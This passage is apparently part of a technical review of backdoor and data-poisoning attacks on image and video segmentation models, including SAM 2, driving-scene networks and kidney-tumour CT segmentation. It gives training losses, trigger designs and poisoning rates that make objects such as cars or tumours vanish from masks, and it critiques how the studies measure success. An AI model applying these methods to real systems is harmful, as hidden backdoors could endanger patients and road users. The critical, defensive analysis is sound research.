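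These figures show the failure but do not fully explain it. It is not obvious why the clean and triggered samples don't conflict during training, since the correct answer is an object for the clean sample and an empty mask for the triggered one.

The team also mapped the encoder's attention using attention rollout, which combines the attention in all of the encoder's layers into one heat map of the frame. After ordinary poisoning, the heat maps for clean and triggered frames were almost identical. Both highlighted the main object and parts of the background, with no peak at the patch.

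The image encoder probably highlights the object because it is conspicuous, as the objects that users select in these videos usually are. The paper describes this as attention staying on the object that the prompt specifies. That can't be literally true of the encoder, because Ravi and colleagues designed it to process each frame without the prompt, which takes effect later, in the decoder.

This may explain why ordinary poisoning fails. Training normally measures the error on the final mask, so corrections reach the encoder only through the decoder. The decoder is already strongly trained to outline whatever is at the user's click or box. When only one sample in twenty has an empty mask as its target, training may never override that tendency for long enough to teach the encoder to detect a small patch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but BadVSFM avoids the problem by training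 the encoder without the decoder.

### The two stages of BadVSFM

In stage 1, the attacker changes only the image encoder. They choose a target embedding, e*, and train the encoder to produce something close to it for any frame that contains the trigger. For clean frames, the encoder has to keep producing nearly the same embedding as a reference encoder without a backdoor, E₀. With E for the encoder, T for the trigger function and d for a measure of distance, the attacker minimises

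L₁ = d(E(T(x)), e*) + λ₁ d(E(x), E₀(x)).

The first term plants the backdoor, the second preserves clean performance, and the weight λ₁ balances them. The formula contains no prompt, so a click or box cannot steer the encoder back towards the real object during training.

In stage 2, the attacker keeps the new encoder fixed and trains only the mask decoder, D. The training includes clicks, boxes and masks as prompts. If P is the prompt encoder, r the prompt, m the target mask and D₀ the reference decoder, the attacker minimises

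L₂ = S(D(E(T(x)), P(r)), m) + λ₂ ‖D(E(x), P(r)) − D₀(E(x), P(r))‖².

Here S measures the mismatch between the decoder's output and the target mask. It adds together two standard losses, cross-entropy, which judges each pixel separately, and Dice loss, which judges the overlap of the whole mask. The other term penalises the decoder if its output for a clean frame differs from the reference decoder's. (Both formulas leave out SAM 2's memory.)

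Suppose a user draws a box around a cyclist in a video that contains the trigger. The encoder turns the first frame into an embedding close to e*, which contains little information about the cyclist. The decoder combines this embedding with the box and returns an empty mask, as stage 2 trained it to do. The memory encoder then stores the empty mask with the frame's embedding, and SAM 2 uses both when it processes the next frame. Without the trigger, the encoder produces an ordinary embedding and the decoder outlines the cyclist.

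After this training, the gradients of clean and triggered frames conflicted, with a mean cosine similarity of −0.214 and negative values for 95.2% of pairs. The heat maps also changed, with a clear peak at the patch in triggered frames and attention on object outlines and textures in clean ones. However, stage 1 explicitly trains the model to produce different embeddings for clean and triggered frames, so some conflict between their gradients is expected. The negative cosine confirms that the training worked as designed, but it isn't independent proof that a successful backdoor requires conflicting gradients.

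Leaving out one stage of the attack at a time gives better evidence. The table shows the results on DAVIS with the BadNets patch and an empty target mask.

| Training | ASR, click | ASR, box | ASR, mask | Clean mean IoU, click | Clean mean IoU, box | Clean mean IoU, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 only | 94.4% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 0.389 | 0.726 | 0.865 |
| Stage 2 only | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.512 | 0.784 | 0.847 |
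| Both stages | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% | 0.556 | 0.852 | 0.895 |

The decoder could not learn the backdoor with the original encoder, even when the attacker trained it specifically to do so. Replacing only the encoder made the attack work in over 94% of frames with a click or a box. Stage 2 slightly lowered those two success rates and strengthened the attack only for mask prompts. Its main benefit was to repair clean performance, raising mean IoU with a click from 0.389 to 0.556.

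The original decoder probably returns an empty mask because Ravi and colleagues trained SAM 2 to do so when the object is out of sight. If the encoder removes all trace of the cyclist from the embedding, the decoder would be expected to respond as if the cyclist were absent. A circular target mask would presumably depend much more on stage 2, since nothing would lead the original decoder to output a circle, but the team tested the stages separately only with an empty target.

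Replacing the victim's decoder with a genuine copy would probably not remove the backdoor, because the stage 1 model already combines a backdoored encoder with a decoder that the attacker never modified. Replacing the encoder looks more promising, because stage 2 failed on its own.

The choice of loss in stage 2 also matters, because a poor choice can partly undo the backdoor. ASR with a box fell to 61.1% with Dice loss alone and to 64.2% with cross-entropy alone, compared with 94.5% after stage 1, before any decoder training. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ made little difference, as ASR with a click stayed between 93% and 95% when the team varied each weight from 0.5 to 2.

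### Why a fuller prompt resists the attack

BadVSFM is a training method that works with different triggers. The next table shows its ASR on DAVIS with each of the four triggers, at the same 5% poisoning rate where ordinary poisoning failed. All models were trained for five epochs in total, so BadVSFM did not benefit from longer training.

| Trigger | Click | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
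| Blended texture | 95.3% | 94.1% | 66.1% |
| WaNet warping | 85.5% | 87.0% | 43.6% |
| FIBA low-frequency change | 64.9% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

The results on LVOS were similar. The blended texture, for example, had an ASR of 95.1% with a click, 94.3% with a box and 64.0% with a mask. The two triggers that are hard to see did worse than the visible ones on both datasets, and FIBA did worst.

The attack succeeded almost as often with a box prompt as with a click, except with FIBA. Compared with a box, a mask prompt cut ASR by about 30% for the blended texture and by about half for the other three triggers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information in the prompt. A click marks one position, a box gives the approximate extent of the object, and a mask gives its exact outline in the first frame, which makes it harder for the attack to force a wrong output.

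SAM 2's normal accuracy fits this explanation. Across 17 video datasets, Ravi and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 64.7 out of 100 with one click, 74.4 with a box and 79.3 with a correct mask in the first frame. During training, the initial prompt was a mask half of the time, a click a quarter of the time and a box a quarter of the time, so SAM 2 was trained more on following masks than on following clicks or boxes.

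SAM 2's memory probably adds to the effect, because it keeps the prompted frame for the rest of the video. After a click on a triggered frame, the stored mask is likely to be empty, which helps the attacker. If the user instead supplies a correct mask and the model accepts it, the memory contains the object's true outline, which every later frame can use. However, the memory also contains the first frame's embedding, which still carries the effect of the trigger. Measuring ASR frame by frame would show how much the memory contributes.

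The tests put the trigger in every frame, so the model never had a clean memory to rely on. The attack might do worse if the trigger appeared partway through a video, even if the first prompt was only a click. For example, a driver-assistance camera that had followed a pedestrian for several seconds before a trigger came into view would have several clean frames in memory.

Prompts have also been an obstacle for research on adversarial noise. *Vanish into Thin Air*, which introduces a single noise pattern meant to disrupt SAM 2 on many videos, lists two main difficulties. The prompt guides the model, and consecutive frames share content that helps it recover. To make the noise work regardless of the prompt, the method divides each frame into regions and assigns a random prompt to each one. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) reports that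 attacks developed with one fixed prompt become much less effective when the prompts vary. BadVSFM instead handles varied prompts by changing the embedding before any prompt has an influence.

Mask prompts protect less well when the attacker poisons more of the data. With the BadNets patch, raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 15% increased ASR with a mask from 47.2% to 74.3%, while ASR with a box rose only from 89.6% to 95.3% and ASR with a click stayed between 91.5% and 95.2%. Clean mean IoU hardly changed. This attacker publishes only the finished model, so nobody else sees the training data and a high poisoning rate carries no risk of discovery. A determined attacker could therefore exceed the 48.3% ASR with a mask at a 5% poisoning rate.

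Few users supply a mask, because drawing an accurate outline by hand is slow and avoiding that work is the main reason to use a promptable model.

### Asking for a circle instead of nothing

Most of the experiments used an empty target mask. In one test, the team instead trained the model to output a circle in the centre of the frame with a radius of 18% of the frame's shorter side. They report an ASR of 42.0% with click prompts, 38.0% with box prompts and 14.7% with mask prompts.

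The 42.0% is an average IoU with the circle, not the share of frames in which the attack succeeded. The same average could reflect very different degrees of control over the model. The model could have drawn a perfect circle in 42% of the frames and nothing near it in the rest, or its output in every frame could have contained the whole circle but been more than twice as large.

The team also gives no score for a clean model on this test. The main subject of a video is often near the centre of the frame, where its correct mask would partly overlap with the circle. The experiments show that BadVSFM can reliably erase an object, but they provide much weaker evidence that it can impose a particular shape.

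### Moving, replacing and degrading the trigger

The position of the patch made little difference. The team tried all four corners, the centre and a random position, and ASR ranged from 92.8% to 95.4% with a click, from 88.5% to 92.5% with a box and from 46.0% to 48.3% with a mask. ASR with a click was still 95.4% when the position was random and the model could not rely on finding the patch in one place. By contrast, ASR in the basic Influencer attack fell as the trigger moved away from the car. BadVSFM trains the encoder to replace the embedding of the whole frame, which may be why the distance between trigger and object matters less.

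The team also used everyday objects as triggers. They generated a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball in the lower left of each frame so that it looked like part of the scene. With a click as the prompt, ASR was 93.7% for the leaf, 91.3% for the cone and 92.2% for the baseball. The paper calls these physical triggers, but they were computer-generated and added to existing videos. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would respond to all real traffic cones or only to generated ones. If it responded to all of them, users would soon notice the backdoor, because cones are common on streets.

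The revised version of the paper adds a test of real-world conditions that might affect a printed patch. The team digitally altered the images to imitate poor light, blur, compression, rotation and objects covering part of the patch. The table shows a selection of the results. The scores for the unaltered patch differ slightly from those in the main results.

| Change | Click | Box | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
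| None | 91.8% | 93.1% | 42.7% |
| Darker | 91.6% | 91.9% | 35.9% |
| Patch rotated by 45° | 82.5% | 77.5% | 41.6% |
| Patch at half size | 76.4% | 75.9% | 36.3% |
| Local motion blur | 73.8% | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| Three quarters of the patch covered | 68.1% | 66.0% | 35.7% |
| Strong JPEG compression (quality 10) | 98.0% | 96.8% | 76.1% |

The backdoor still worked to some degree after every change. Covering half of the patch had almost no effect. With three quarters covered, the object still disappeared from about two thirds of the frames when the user supplied a click or a box. Motion blur, a smaller patch and a rotation of 45° also weakened the attack noticeably. A camera passing a distant trigger at speed would make the patch both blurred and small.

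Strong compression made the attack appear more successful, especially with a mask prompt, where ASR rose from 42.7% to 76.1%. This is probably because compression damages the rest of the image, not because it makes the patch easier to recognise. The damage may leave the model with less evidence of the object to counter the trigger, or it may make the model lose the object even without the trigger. Running the same model on compressed frames without a patch would distinguish these two possibilities.

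These simulations cannot replace filming a real trigger. When Lan and colleagues printed their trigger and tested it outdoors, their improved methods lost most of their advantage over the basic one. BadVSFM has not yet been tested this way.

### Other models in the SAM 2 family

Zhang, Sun and colleagues repeated the attack on four models derived from SAM 2. Two were medical models, MedSAM2 and BioSAM2. The others were EdgeTAM, a lighter version for phones and similar devices, and SAM2-Long, which changes how the memory works so that the model can follow objects through long videos. On DAVIS with the BadNets patch, the attack's ASR on EdgeTAM was 93.2% with a click and 92.1% with a box. With the blended texture, its ASR on SAM2-Long was 92.3% with a click and 86.5% with a box.

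The attack also succeeded on SAM2-Long, which shows that using the memory differently doesn't stop it. This adds little evidence about other kinds of model, because SAM2-Long changes SAM 2's memory without retraining the model. All five models in the study, which did not include SAM 3, have an image encoder that works without the prompt and a decoder that receives it.

### How well clean performance survives

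The paper describes the loss of clean performance as limited, but whether that is right depends on the comparison. The table gives mean IoU on clean DAVIS frames for the BadNets patch, followed by J&F, a standard video segmentation score that averages region accuracy (J) and boundary accuracy (F).

| Prompt | Clean model | Ordinary poisoning | BadVSFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.642 / 0.526 | 0.425 / 0.256 | 0.556 / 0.377 |
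| Box | 0.902 / 0.729 | 0.781 / 0.455 | 0.852 / 0.586 |
| Mask | 0.909 / 0.740 | 0.887 / 0.628 | 0.895 / 0.643 |

BadVSFM performs better than ordinary poisoning in every row, but a victim would care more about how it compares with the clean model. Relative to that model, J&F with a click falls by 28%, from 0.526 to 0.377, and mean IoU falls by 13% with a click, 6% with a box and 2% with a mask. Someone who tested the download alongside the genuine SAM 2 with clicks on DAVIS would notice the difference, though someone who used only mask prompts and looked only at mean IoU probably would not.

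The J&F scores also have a problem of their own. For the boundary part, the paper prints the formula

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

with precision defined as |P ∩ G| / |P| and recall as |P ∩ G| / |G|, where P is the predicted mask and G the correct one. Inserting these definitions gives 2 |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|), which is simply Dice. Since Dice is never lower than IoU for the same pair of masks, the average of the two could never be lower than mean IoU. In the table, J&F is lower than mean IoU in all nine cases, so the printed formula can't be the one that produced the scores.

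The benchmark defines F differently. *The 2017 DAVIS Challenge on Video Object Segmentation* (2017) bases F on precision and recall, calculated by matching the pixels on the boundary of the predicted mask with those on the boundary of the correct mask. This version of F can be lower than IoU, for example when a mask covers the right area but has a ragged edge. The team may have used this version but printed the wrong formula.

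Even that doesn't fully account for the scores. With a mask prompt, Ravi and colleagues report a J&F of 90.2 out of 100 on the DAVIS validation videos for SAM 2 with the same base-plus encoder, while the clean model in the BadVSFM study scores 0.740. The clean model's mean IoU of 0.909 is roughly in line with their result, so the discrepancy seems to lie in F. If J is the mean IoU in the table, the clean model's F with a mask prompt is 2 × 0.740 − 0.909 = 0.571. The BadVSFM team may have matched boundaries more strictly than the benchmark does.

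The J&F scores are still usable for comparing models within the study if the team calculated them all in the same way. If so, F with a click prompt fell from 0.410 in the clean model to 0.198 in the backdoored one, so the backdoor damaged the outlines much more than the overall area. This damage would matter to someone measuring a tumour's edge, and a check based on mean IoU alone would largely miss it.

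On LVOS, by contrast, mean IoU with the BadNets patch and a click fell only from 0.600 to 0.575. It rose from 0.607 to 0.875 with a box and from 0.882 to 0.920 with a mask, so the backdoored model did better than the clean one with those two prompts. Retraining on LVOS videos may have adapted the model to that dataset and outweighed any harm from the backdoor. The clean model's score with a box is also suspiciously low, since it is only 0.007 above its score with a click, whereas on DAVIS the box raised mean IoU by 0.26.

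## Optimised triggers and three ways to falsify a SAM mask, 2025 to 2026

BadVSFM works because its attacker rewrites the training procedure. An attacker who can only add poisoned samples to someone else's dataset must instead make those samples easier for the model to learn from. *ConSeg*, from July 2025, and *Poisoning the Pixels*, from March 2026, describe ways to do this on fixed-class models. The second paper also reports attack success rates (ASRs) above 90% on a small SAM 2, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of ordinary poisoning in the video study.

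### Imitating the target's surroundings

A segmentation model learns which classes tend to appear together, such as cars and roads. *ConSeg* attributes the weakness of earlier attacks to this knowledge. If an attacker relabels a cyclist as road, the new label contradicts what the model has learned about where roads lie and what surrounds them. *ConSeg* reports that the attack is easier when the target class often appears alongside the victim class, and its method is designed to create that advantage artificially.

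Their trigger is a real object, such as a motorcycle, which they cut out of one training image and paste into others. They paste its label too, so the label map still matches the picture. They then relabel the victim as the target class and add a small amount of label noise. For the target class "road", the five classes that most often share an image with it are background, pavement, car, person and terrain. For each of these classes, they pick four random pixels inside the victim and give them that class's label. This alters 20 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, or 0.03%, whereas the random labelling in the Influencer attack changed 50,000.

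The team poisoned 10% of the training images and tested six networks on three datasets, including the driving-scene dataset BDD100K. ASR here is the share of victim pixels that the model labels as the target class. The table shows the average over the six networks.

| Dataset and change | Hidden Backdoor Attack | Influencer Backdoor Attack | ConSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, rider to road | 84.1% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
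| BDD100K, person to pavement | 80.8% | 87.7% | 97.6% |
| PASCAL VOC, person to cat | 85.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |

The paper reports an average gain of 15.55% over the Hidden Backdoor Attack, although its own results give 14.3 percentage points. Most of ConSeg's advantage over the Influencer attack comes from BDD100K. ConSeg appeals to an attacker mainly because it gets these results with a natural object, while the Influencer attack needs a conspicuous cartoon.

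The 20 pixels seem to help. In a comparison that changed nothing else, they raised ASR on every network tested, and five co-occurring classes worked better than one, two or three. It is less clear why they help. Real roads in a label map don't contain isolated pixels of pavement or car, so the added pixels are a poor imitation of a road's surroundings. The team criticises the lack of an explanation for why random labelling works in the Influencer attack, but their own attack largely lacks one too.

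When the team replaced the trigger motorcycle with six different ones, three of them from another dataset, ASR stayed between 94.1% and 94.5%. They present this as robustness, but it suggests that ordinary motorcycles in traffic might also activate the backdoor. The results would be the same if the model had learned to label riders as road whether or not a trigger was present. The paper gives no figure for riders in images without a trigger, and a loss confined to one rare class would lower the mean IoU over all classes by only a point or two. It also doesn't report the clean performance of a model without a backdoor.

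ConSeg can't be applied directly to SAM. A SAM mask has only two values, object and background, so there are no co-occurring classes whose labels an attacker could scatter.

### Invented cars, single cars and red cars

In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues introduced BadSeg, which covers a wider range of falsified labels. They divide classes into countable objects, such as cars and people, and background, such as road, pavement and sky. An attacker can relabel a victim class of either kind as a target class of either kind, which gives four attacks. The table shows the example they tested on BDD100K for each attack, with the range of ASRs across three networks. ASR is again the share of victim pixels that receive the target label.

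| Attack | Example | Possible consequence | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object | Car becomes person | The car misjudges what is in front of it | 0.91–0.94 |
| Object to background | Car becomes road | An obstacle disappears | 0.91–0.94 |
| Background to object | Road becomes car | An obstacle appears on an empty road | 0.96–0.98 |
| Background to background | Pavement becomes road | The pavement looks drivable | 0.91–0.93 |

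These figures match the results for a poisoning rate of 20%, or one training image in five. At 5%, the four attacks still reached 0.88 to 0.93 on ConvNeXt, the most modern of the three networks.

The paper describes clean performance as largely preserved, which is true of ConvNeXt but not of PSPNet, an older network. ConvNeXt's mean IoU was 0.632 without a backdoor and about 0.63 with one. PSPNet's fell from 0.589 to 0.491 in the pavement attack and to 0.498 in the invented-car attack. A developer who knew PSPNet's normal score on this dataset would notice a drop of that size.

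Two finer variants restrict when the backdoor acts. In the instance-level attack, the trigger affects only the car it is on. Neither the Hidden Backdoor nor the Influencer attack was designed to do this. With one targeted car per image, ASR was 0.89 for car to person and 0.91 for car to road. In the conditional attack, the trigger works only on a red car. ASR was between 0.95 and 0.99 for car to person, and between 0.90 and 0.92 for car to road.

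Those last figures show that the trigger works on red cars. They don't establish that the colour matters, because the paper uses only pictures, not rates, to show what the trigger does to blue or white cars. This matters for detection because a tester who tries suspicious patches on cars of every colour would miss a truly conditional backdoor most of the time.

### Searching for a trigger on a stand-in model

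Earlier attackers picked their triggers by hand. Zhang, Tian and colleagues search for one automatically, although their attacker can't see the victim's model. The attacker first trains a surrogate model for the same task, using driving images they have collected and the training samples they control. The attacker then searches for a trigger that makes the surrogate's output as close as possible to the false label map, expecting it to work on the victim's model too.

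The search covers five properties of the trigger. For an attack on an object, it chooses from 4 shapes, 6 sizes, 3 positions, 5 numbers of copies and 7 levels of opacity, which makes 2,520 combinations. Training usually adjusts a number in small steps that reduce the error, but this doesn't work for shape because the choice between a circle and a triangle has no intermediate values.

The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, an existing technique, gets round this by replacing each choice with a weighted mixture of the options. Every option i has a probability ξᵢ, which the search can adjust gradually, and its weight in the mixture is

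ηᵢ = exp((log ξᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log ξⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ).

Gᵢ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the temperature τ controls how evenly the options mix. With this noise, option i has the largest value of log ξᵢ + Gᵢ with a probability of exactly ξᵢ. The search therefore sometimes tries unlikely options and doesn't settle too early.

Suppose a circle, a triangle and a square have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without noise, a temperature of 1 gives them weights equal to those probabilities, so the trigger is a blend of all three shapes. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights are about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001, so the trigger is almost entirely a circle. The search starts with blends so that it can use the error on the surrogate to determine which probabilities to raise. It then gradually lowers the temperature and finally keeps the most probable option for each property.

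It is doubtful how much the search adds. All four shapes performed about equally well, with ASRs between 0.92 and 0.95 for car to road. A logo, a larger trigger and a more opaque trigger each scored slightly higher on that task than the setting used in the main experiments, although the paper concludes that the settings found by the search consistently perform best. For pavement to road, the search chose ten triangles, but the headline figure matches a result with five circles.

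Two properties did make a large difference. One trigger was enough for a car, but for the pavement a single small trigger gave an ASR of only 0.49, compared with 0.93 for five and 0.95 for ten. Position mattered when a car was supposed to disappear:

| Position of the trigger | Car to person | Car to road |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the car | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random position on the car | 0.93 | 0.89 |
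| Random position outside the car | 0.90 | 0.70 |

An attacker could have predicted both results, since a model more easily associates a trigger with a car when the trigger is on the car, and covering a wide pavement takes several triggers. The team suggests sticking a printed trigger on the back of a parked vehicle but tested only digital images.

### Why trains stayed trains

BadSeg also chooses which classes to confuse. Inside the surrogate, every pixel has a feature vector, a list of numbers that the model uses to decide on a label. The attacker averages these vectors over all the pixels of a class to get the class's centre, μ, and measures the distance between two classes i and j as

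d(i, j) = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖.

A short distance means the model already represents the two classes similarly, so training has to change less to make the model confuse them. On ConvNeXt, building and vegetation were the closest pair, followed by car and road. The closest pair in which both classes are objects was person and car, which ranked eighteenth.

The evidence for this principle is mixed. With cars as the victims, the team tried eleven background classes as targets, and the choice hardly affected ASR. It ranged from 0.906 to 0.943, with road the highest, and 0.925 of car pixels became sky when sky was the target. The choice of victim had a large effect, as the next table shows with road as the target throughout.

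| Victim | ASR |
|---|---|
| Car | 0.943 |
| Bicycle | 0.797 |
| Bus | 0.785 |
| Person | 0.750 |
| Truck | 0.726 |
| Rider | 0.405 |
| Motorcycle | 0.405 |
| Train | 0.014 |

The team attributes the failure on trains to their rarity in the dataset, which leaves few poisoned samples from which the model can learn to label a train as road. They also plot these ASRs against distance and find that closer classes are easier to confuse. However, rarity and distance are hard to separate, because the surrogate also has few examples of trains and may place their centre unreliably. An experiment with equal numbers of poisoned pixels for each victim class would show how much distance contributes by itself.

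ConSeg turned at least 94% of rider pixels into road on Cityscapes, which suggests that distance isn't decisive. BadSeg managed 41% on BDD100K. The datasets and the attacks both differ, so the comparison can't identify the cause, but it shows that riders are not inherently resistant. The train result reminds defenders that a reported ASR applies to one pair of classes. A dataset's poisoning rate can be 20% overall and close to zero for the class that an attacker most wants to hide.

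### From false labels to false masks

SAM raises a different problem for BadSeg, because it has no class labels to swap. Zhang, Tian and colleagues therefore drop the choice of classes and keep the surrogate and the trigger search. In this version, BadSeg-SAM, the attacker falsifies the mask itself in one of three ways:

- Mask distortion changes the mask's shape, position or extent. If the user clicks on the liquid in a flask, the mask might stop halfway up.
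- Mask erasure removes the mask entirely, like the empty target in the BadVSFM experiments.
- Mask injection produces a mask in a place where there is no object.

The team tested all three on LabPicsV1, a set of 2,187 photographs of chemistry experiments and everyday scenes that show materials in mostly transparent vessels. They report an ASR of 0.9134 for distortion, 0.9082 for erasure and 0.9166 for injection.

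These three numbers are the paper's only results for SAM, and according to an appendix, the model was actually the "tiny" version of SAM 2. The paper doesn't give the type of user prompt (a click, a box or something else), the poisoning rate, the parts of the model that the team trained, the trigger's position or the results for a model without a backdoor. It describes clean performance as preserved but gives no figures for SAM 2 to support this.

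The paper also doesn't define ASR for SAM 2. Its general definition is the share of victim-class pixels that the model assigns to the target class, but SAM 2 has no classes. For erasure, the natural equivalent would be the share of the object's pixels that disappear from the mask. Distortion has no obvious equivalent. If the target is a mask with slightly ragged edges, a clean model's output would overlap with it almost completely and could score highly without any attack.

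Injection is the hardest of the three to interpret because SAM's output depends on the prompt. If the user clicks on an empty part of the table, a clean model may well return a mask of something, since Meta trained the original SAM to give a plausible answer to any prompt. If the user clicks on a flask and the mask includes an extra patch of table, the attack is a kind of distortion. Without the prompts and a clean model's score, we can't tell whether 0.9166 means that the backdoor is very effective or that it adds little to normal behaviour.

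The same team also attacked three fixed-class transformers, with ASRs between 0.89 and 0.98. The two that compare all parts of the image with one another from the start were slightly more resistant than Swin, which begins with small neighbourhoods. The team suspects that comparing the whole image dilutes a small trigger, whereas Lan and colleagues had argued that it makes a transformer easier to attack. The differences in the BadSeg experiments are only a few percentage points, so neither explanation has much support or allows a confident prediction about SAM's encoder.

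### Is poisoned data enough?

Guan and colleagues planted a backdoor in SAM through ordinary training on poisoned samples, and BadSeg-SAM appears to do the same to SAM 2. However, Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that this method fails on SAM 2. The table compares the three experiments.

| | BadSAM | BadSeg-SAM | Ordinary poisoning in the BadVSFM study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | SAM with adapters | SAM 2, tiny | SAM 2, base-plus |
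| Images | Photographs of camouflaged animals | Photographs of chemistry experiments | Videos |
| Poisoning rate | 10% | Not stated | 5% |
| Parts trained | Adapters; also the decoder in the 2024 version | Not stated | SAM 2's default training |
| Prompt | Apparently none | Not stated | Click, box or mask |
| Target mask | The trigger icon | Distorted, empty or invented | Empty |
| Score | Similarity to the target mask | ASR, rule not stated | Share of frames with an entirely empty mask |
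| Result | 0.92 | 0.91–0.92 | 0–4% |

BadSAM apparently involved no prompt for the trigger to override, so it can largely be set aside. The main conflict is between 0.908 for erasure on photographs and at most 4% for erasure on videos. Both attacks aim for an empty mask, so the choice of target can't explain the difference.

The scoring rule might explain the gap between the BadSeg result and the video study's. Suppose every triggered mask in the BadSeg experiment lost 91% of its pixels. A pixel-based score would be 0.91, while the video study's rule, which requires a completely empty mask, would give 0%. If instead 91% of the masks were empty and the others intact, both rules would give 91%. The reported 0.908 is compatible with either case. The poisoned video models may also have shrunk many masks without emptying them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues don't report the overlap between the triggered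 output and the correct mask, which would have revealed this. But their attention maps are evidence against a large hidden effect, because the poisoned encoder treated triggered and clean frames almost identically.

Video is a less convincing explanation. SAM 2's memory is empty on the first frame, so the model processes that frame like a photograph. If ordinary poisoning reliably emptied masks in photographs, it should also have emptied many first-frame masks, and the memory would then have tended to carry the empty masks into later frames. An ASR of zero with a box prompt is hard to reconcile with that.

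Which parts of the model were trained could matter more. In the video study, training only the decoder failed, even with a loss designed for the attack, while changing only the encoder succeeded. If BadSeg-SAM retrained only the decoder, its success would contradict this result. If it also trained the encoder, we would still need to explain why ordinary training changed the encoder there but not in the video study.

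One possible reason is the amount of training on triggered samples. The video study used a batch size of one and a poisoning rate of 5%, so an average of 19 clean updates followed each triggered one. BadSeg's main experiments used four times as much poisoned data, though the rate for SAM 2 is unknown. Quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because BadVSFM succeeded on SAM 2 with only 2% of the data poisoned, and BadSeg worked on driving scenes at 5%.

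The trigger's position may matter more. In the video study, the two visible triggers were in a corner of the frame, usually away from the object. BadSeg put its triggers for cars on the car. If it did the same with flasks, the user's click or box pointed the decoder to the area containing the trigger. The prompt would then help the attack, whereas it draws the model away from a trigger in the corner. BadVSFM worked equally well with the trigger in every position, but it trains the encoder separately to recognise the trigger. Nobody has reported testing ordinary poisoning on SAM 2 with the trigger on the object.

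The images might also have mattered. SAM does badly on camouflaged animals, and probably also struggles with transparent vessels that have faint boundaries. Learning to segment such images requires larger changes to the model, which may give a backdoor more opportunity to form. The objects in the video study are mostly easy to see, and before the poisoning began, SAM 2 could already outline them well.

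The video study's negative result is so far better documented than BadSeg-SAM's result, since it covers four triggers, two datasets and three kinds of prompt, with a clean model for comparison. However, it applies only to standard triggers at a 5% poisoning rate. BadSeg-SAM gives reason to suspect that a stronger trigger could succeed, but the paper leaves out too much to establish this. The video study therefore doesn't prove that it is safe to train SAM 2 on data from unknown sources.

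A fairly small experiment could settle the matter. Researchers would train one version of SAM 2 in the ordinary way on poisoned photographs with an empty target mask, once with the trigger in a corner and once with it on the object, at poisoning rates of 5% and 20%. They would prompt the model on every test image with a click and then a box, and give a clean model the same images and prompts. They would report the share of masks that were entirely empty and the share of the object's pixels that disappeared, then repeat the test on video.

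If most masks were empty even with a box prompt, poisoned data alone would be enough for the attack to work, at least on photographs. If the masks only shrank, the dispute would be mainly about scoring. If the attack worked only with the trigger on the object, both teams' results could be correct, and an attacker who can only poison data would need to get the trigger onto the object the user wants to outline.

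## What attack success looks like on medical images

None of the experiments on SAM and SAM 2 described so far used medical images. The clearest wrong-mask attack on medical scans targets an older type of network that takes no prompt. The studies of SAM, MedSAM and the medical versions of SAM 2 either tested the models on everyday videos or mainly pursued a backdoor designed to leave the mask unchanged. Other medical studies attacked image classifiers, which produce no masks. Studies also define "attack success rate" (ASR) differently, so a high figure may not refer to wrong masks.

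### Kidney tumours labelled as kidney

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) attacks networks that outline kidneys and kidney tumours in CT scans. It hides a trigger in the scan's frequency content that is meant to make the network label the tumour as healthy kidney.

A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, from broad, gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. The phases largely determine where edges and shapes appear, so changing some amplitudes and no phases alters a scan's shading and contrast without moving the organs.

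The attacker starts with a trigger image, here an everyday photograph converted to greyscale. Let A_x and P_x be the amplitudes and phases of the scan x, and A_t the amplitudes of the photograph. For the lowest frequencies, the attacker mixes the two sets of amplitudes:

A′ = (1 − α) A_x + α A_t.

All other amplitudes stay as they were. The inverse transform F⁻¹ then rebuilds the scan from the new amplitudes and its own phases:

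T(x) = F⁻¹(A′, P_x).

For the CT scans, α was 0.2 and the mixing affected about 4% of the frequencies. The photograph's shapes do not appear in the scan because the attacker never uses the photograph's phases. With α above 0.2, unnatural shadows appeared.

A different photograph might produce similar shading and activate the backdoor by accident. To prevent this, Feng and colleagues also trained on images that were mixed with other photographs but correctly labeled. In a test on classifying skin lesions, this reduced the share of other photographs that activated the backdoor from 83% to 7%. Scanners also differ in shading and contrast, so without such training a backdoor might activate in ordinary use and be noticed.

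The segmentation test used KiTS-19, a set of CT scans from 210 patients. Feng and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training data, far more than most of the attacks on everyday images. ASR is the share of tumour pixels that the network labels as kidney. The table compares FIBA with three older triggers.

| Trigger | Tumour IoU, clean scans | Tumour IoU, triggered scans | Kidney IoU, triggered scans | ASR |
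|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| White patch (BadNets) | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 59.0% |
| Blended image | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 67.6% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 21.7% |
| FIBA | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 71.4% |

When FIBA's trigger is present, the model still outlines the kidney accurately but labels most of the tumour as kidney, so the output looks like a good segmentation of a kidney with a smaller tumour.

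The study gives no ASR for a clean model, but the warping trigger had an ASR of 21.7% even though it barely changed the tumour's IoU. A network without a working backdoor probably also labels about a fifth of the tumour pixels as kidney, because these tumours are hard to outline. If so, FIBA's trigger accounts for about 50 of the 71 percentage points in its ASR.

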